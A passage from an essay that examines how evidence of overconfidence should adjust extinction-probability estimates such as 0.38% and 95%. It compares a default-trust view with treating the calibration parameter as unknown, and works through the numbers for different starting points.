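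Critics who take this position still need something to replace the quiz results. Sliwa and Horowitz argue that someone with no evidence about her own reliability may trust her reasoning by default, since she would have to reason to get any proof that it works. They admit the odd result that having no evidence is then as good as having evidence of perfect reliability. A critic could use this default to leave extinction estimates unchanged, but it would apply equally to an estimate of 95% and one of 0.38%. People who know how often others have been confidently wrong also have some evidence about their own reliability, so the default doesn't clearly apply to them.

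Critics who reject that default have to treat b as unknown rather than set it to 1. Suppose they think 0.6, 1 and 1.4 are equally likely, so that they expect no overconfidence on average. With even odds as the starting point, 0.38% still rises to 1.3%, and 95% falls to 93%. With a starting point of 0.005%, the same estimates become 0.85% and 68%. Both estimates move towards 50% in each case, because a very low probability has much more room to rise than to fall, and a very high one has more room to fall. This holds only if errors in either direction are equally likely on the log-odds scale. A critic who thinks 0.38% is as likely to be 0.2 percentage points too high as 0.2 points too low has no reason to change it.

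People who accept carry-over and people who reject it are closer than they seem once each side has made its concessions. Starting from even odds, those who accept it would adjust an estimate of 95% to about 88%, and those who reject it but admit that b is unknown would adjust it to about 93%. They would adjust an estimate of 0.38% to 3.7% and 1.3%, respectively. For someone at 95%, the starting point matters far more than this disagreement. With b fixed at 0.8, changing the starting point from 50% to 0.005% lowers the adjusted estimate from 91% to 59%.
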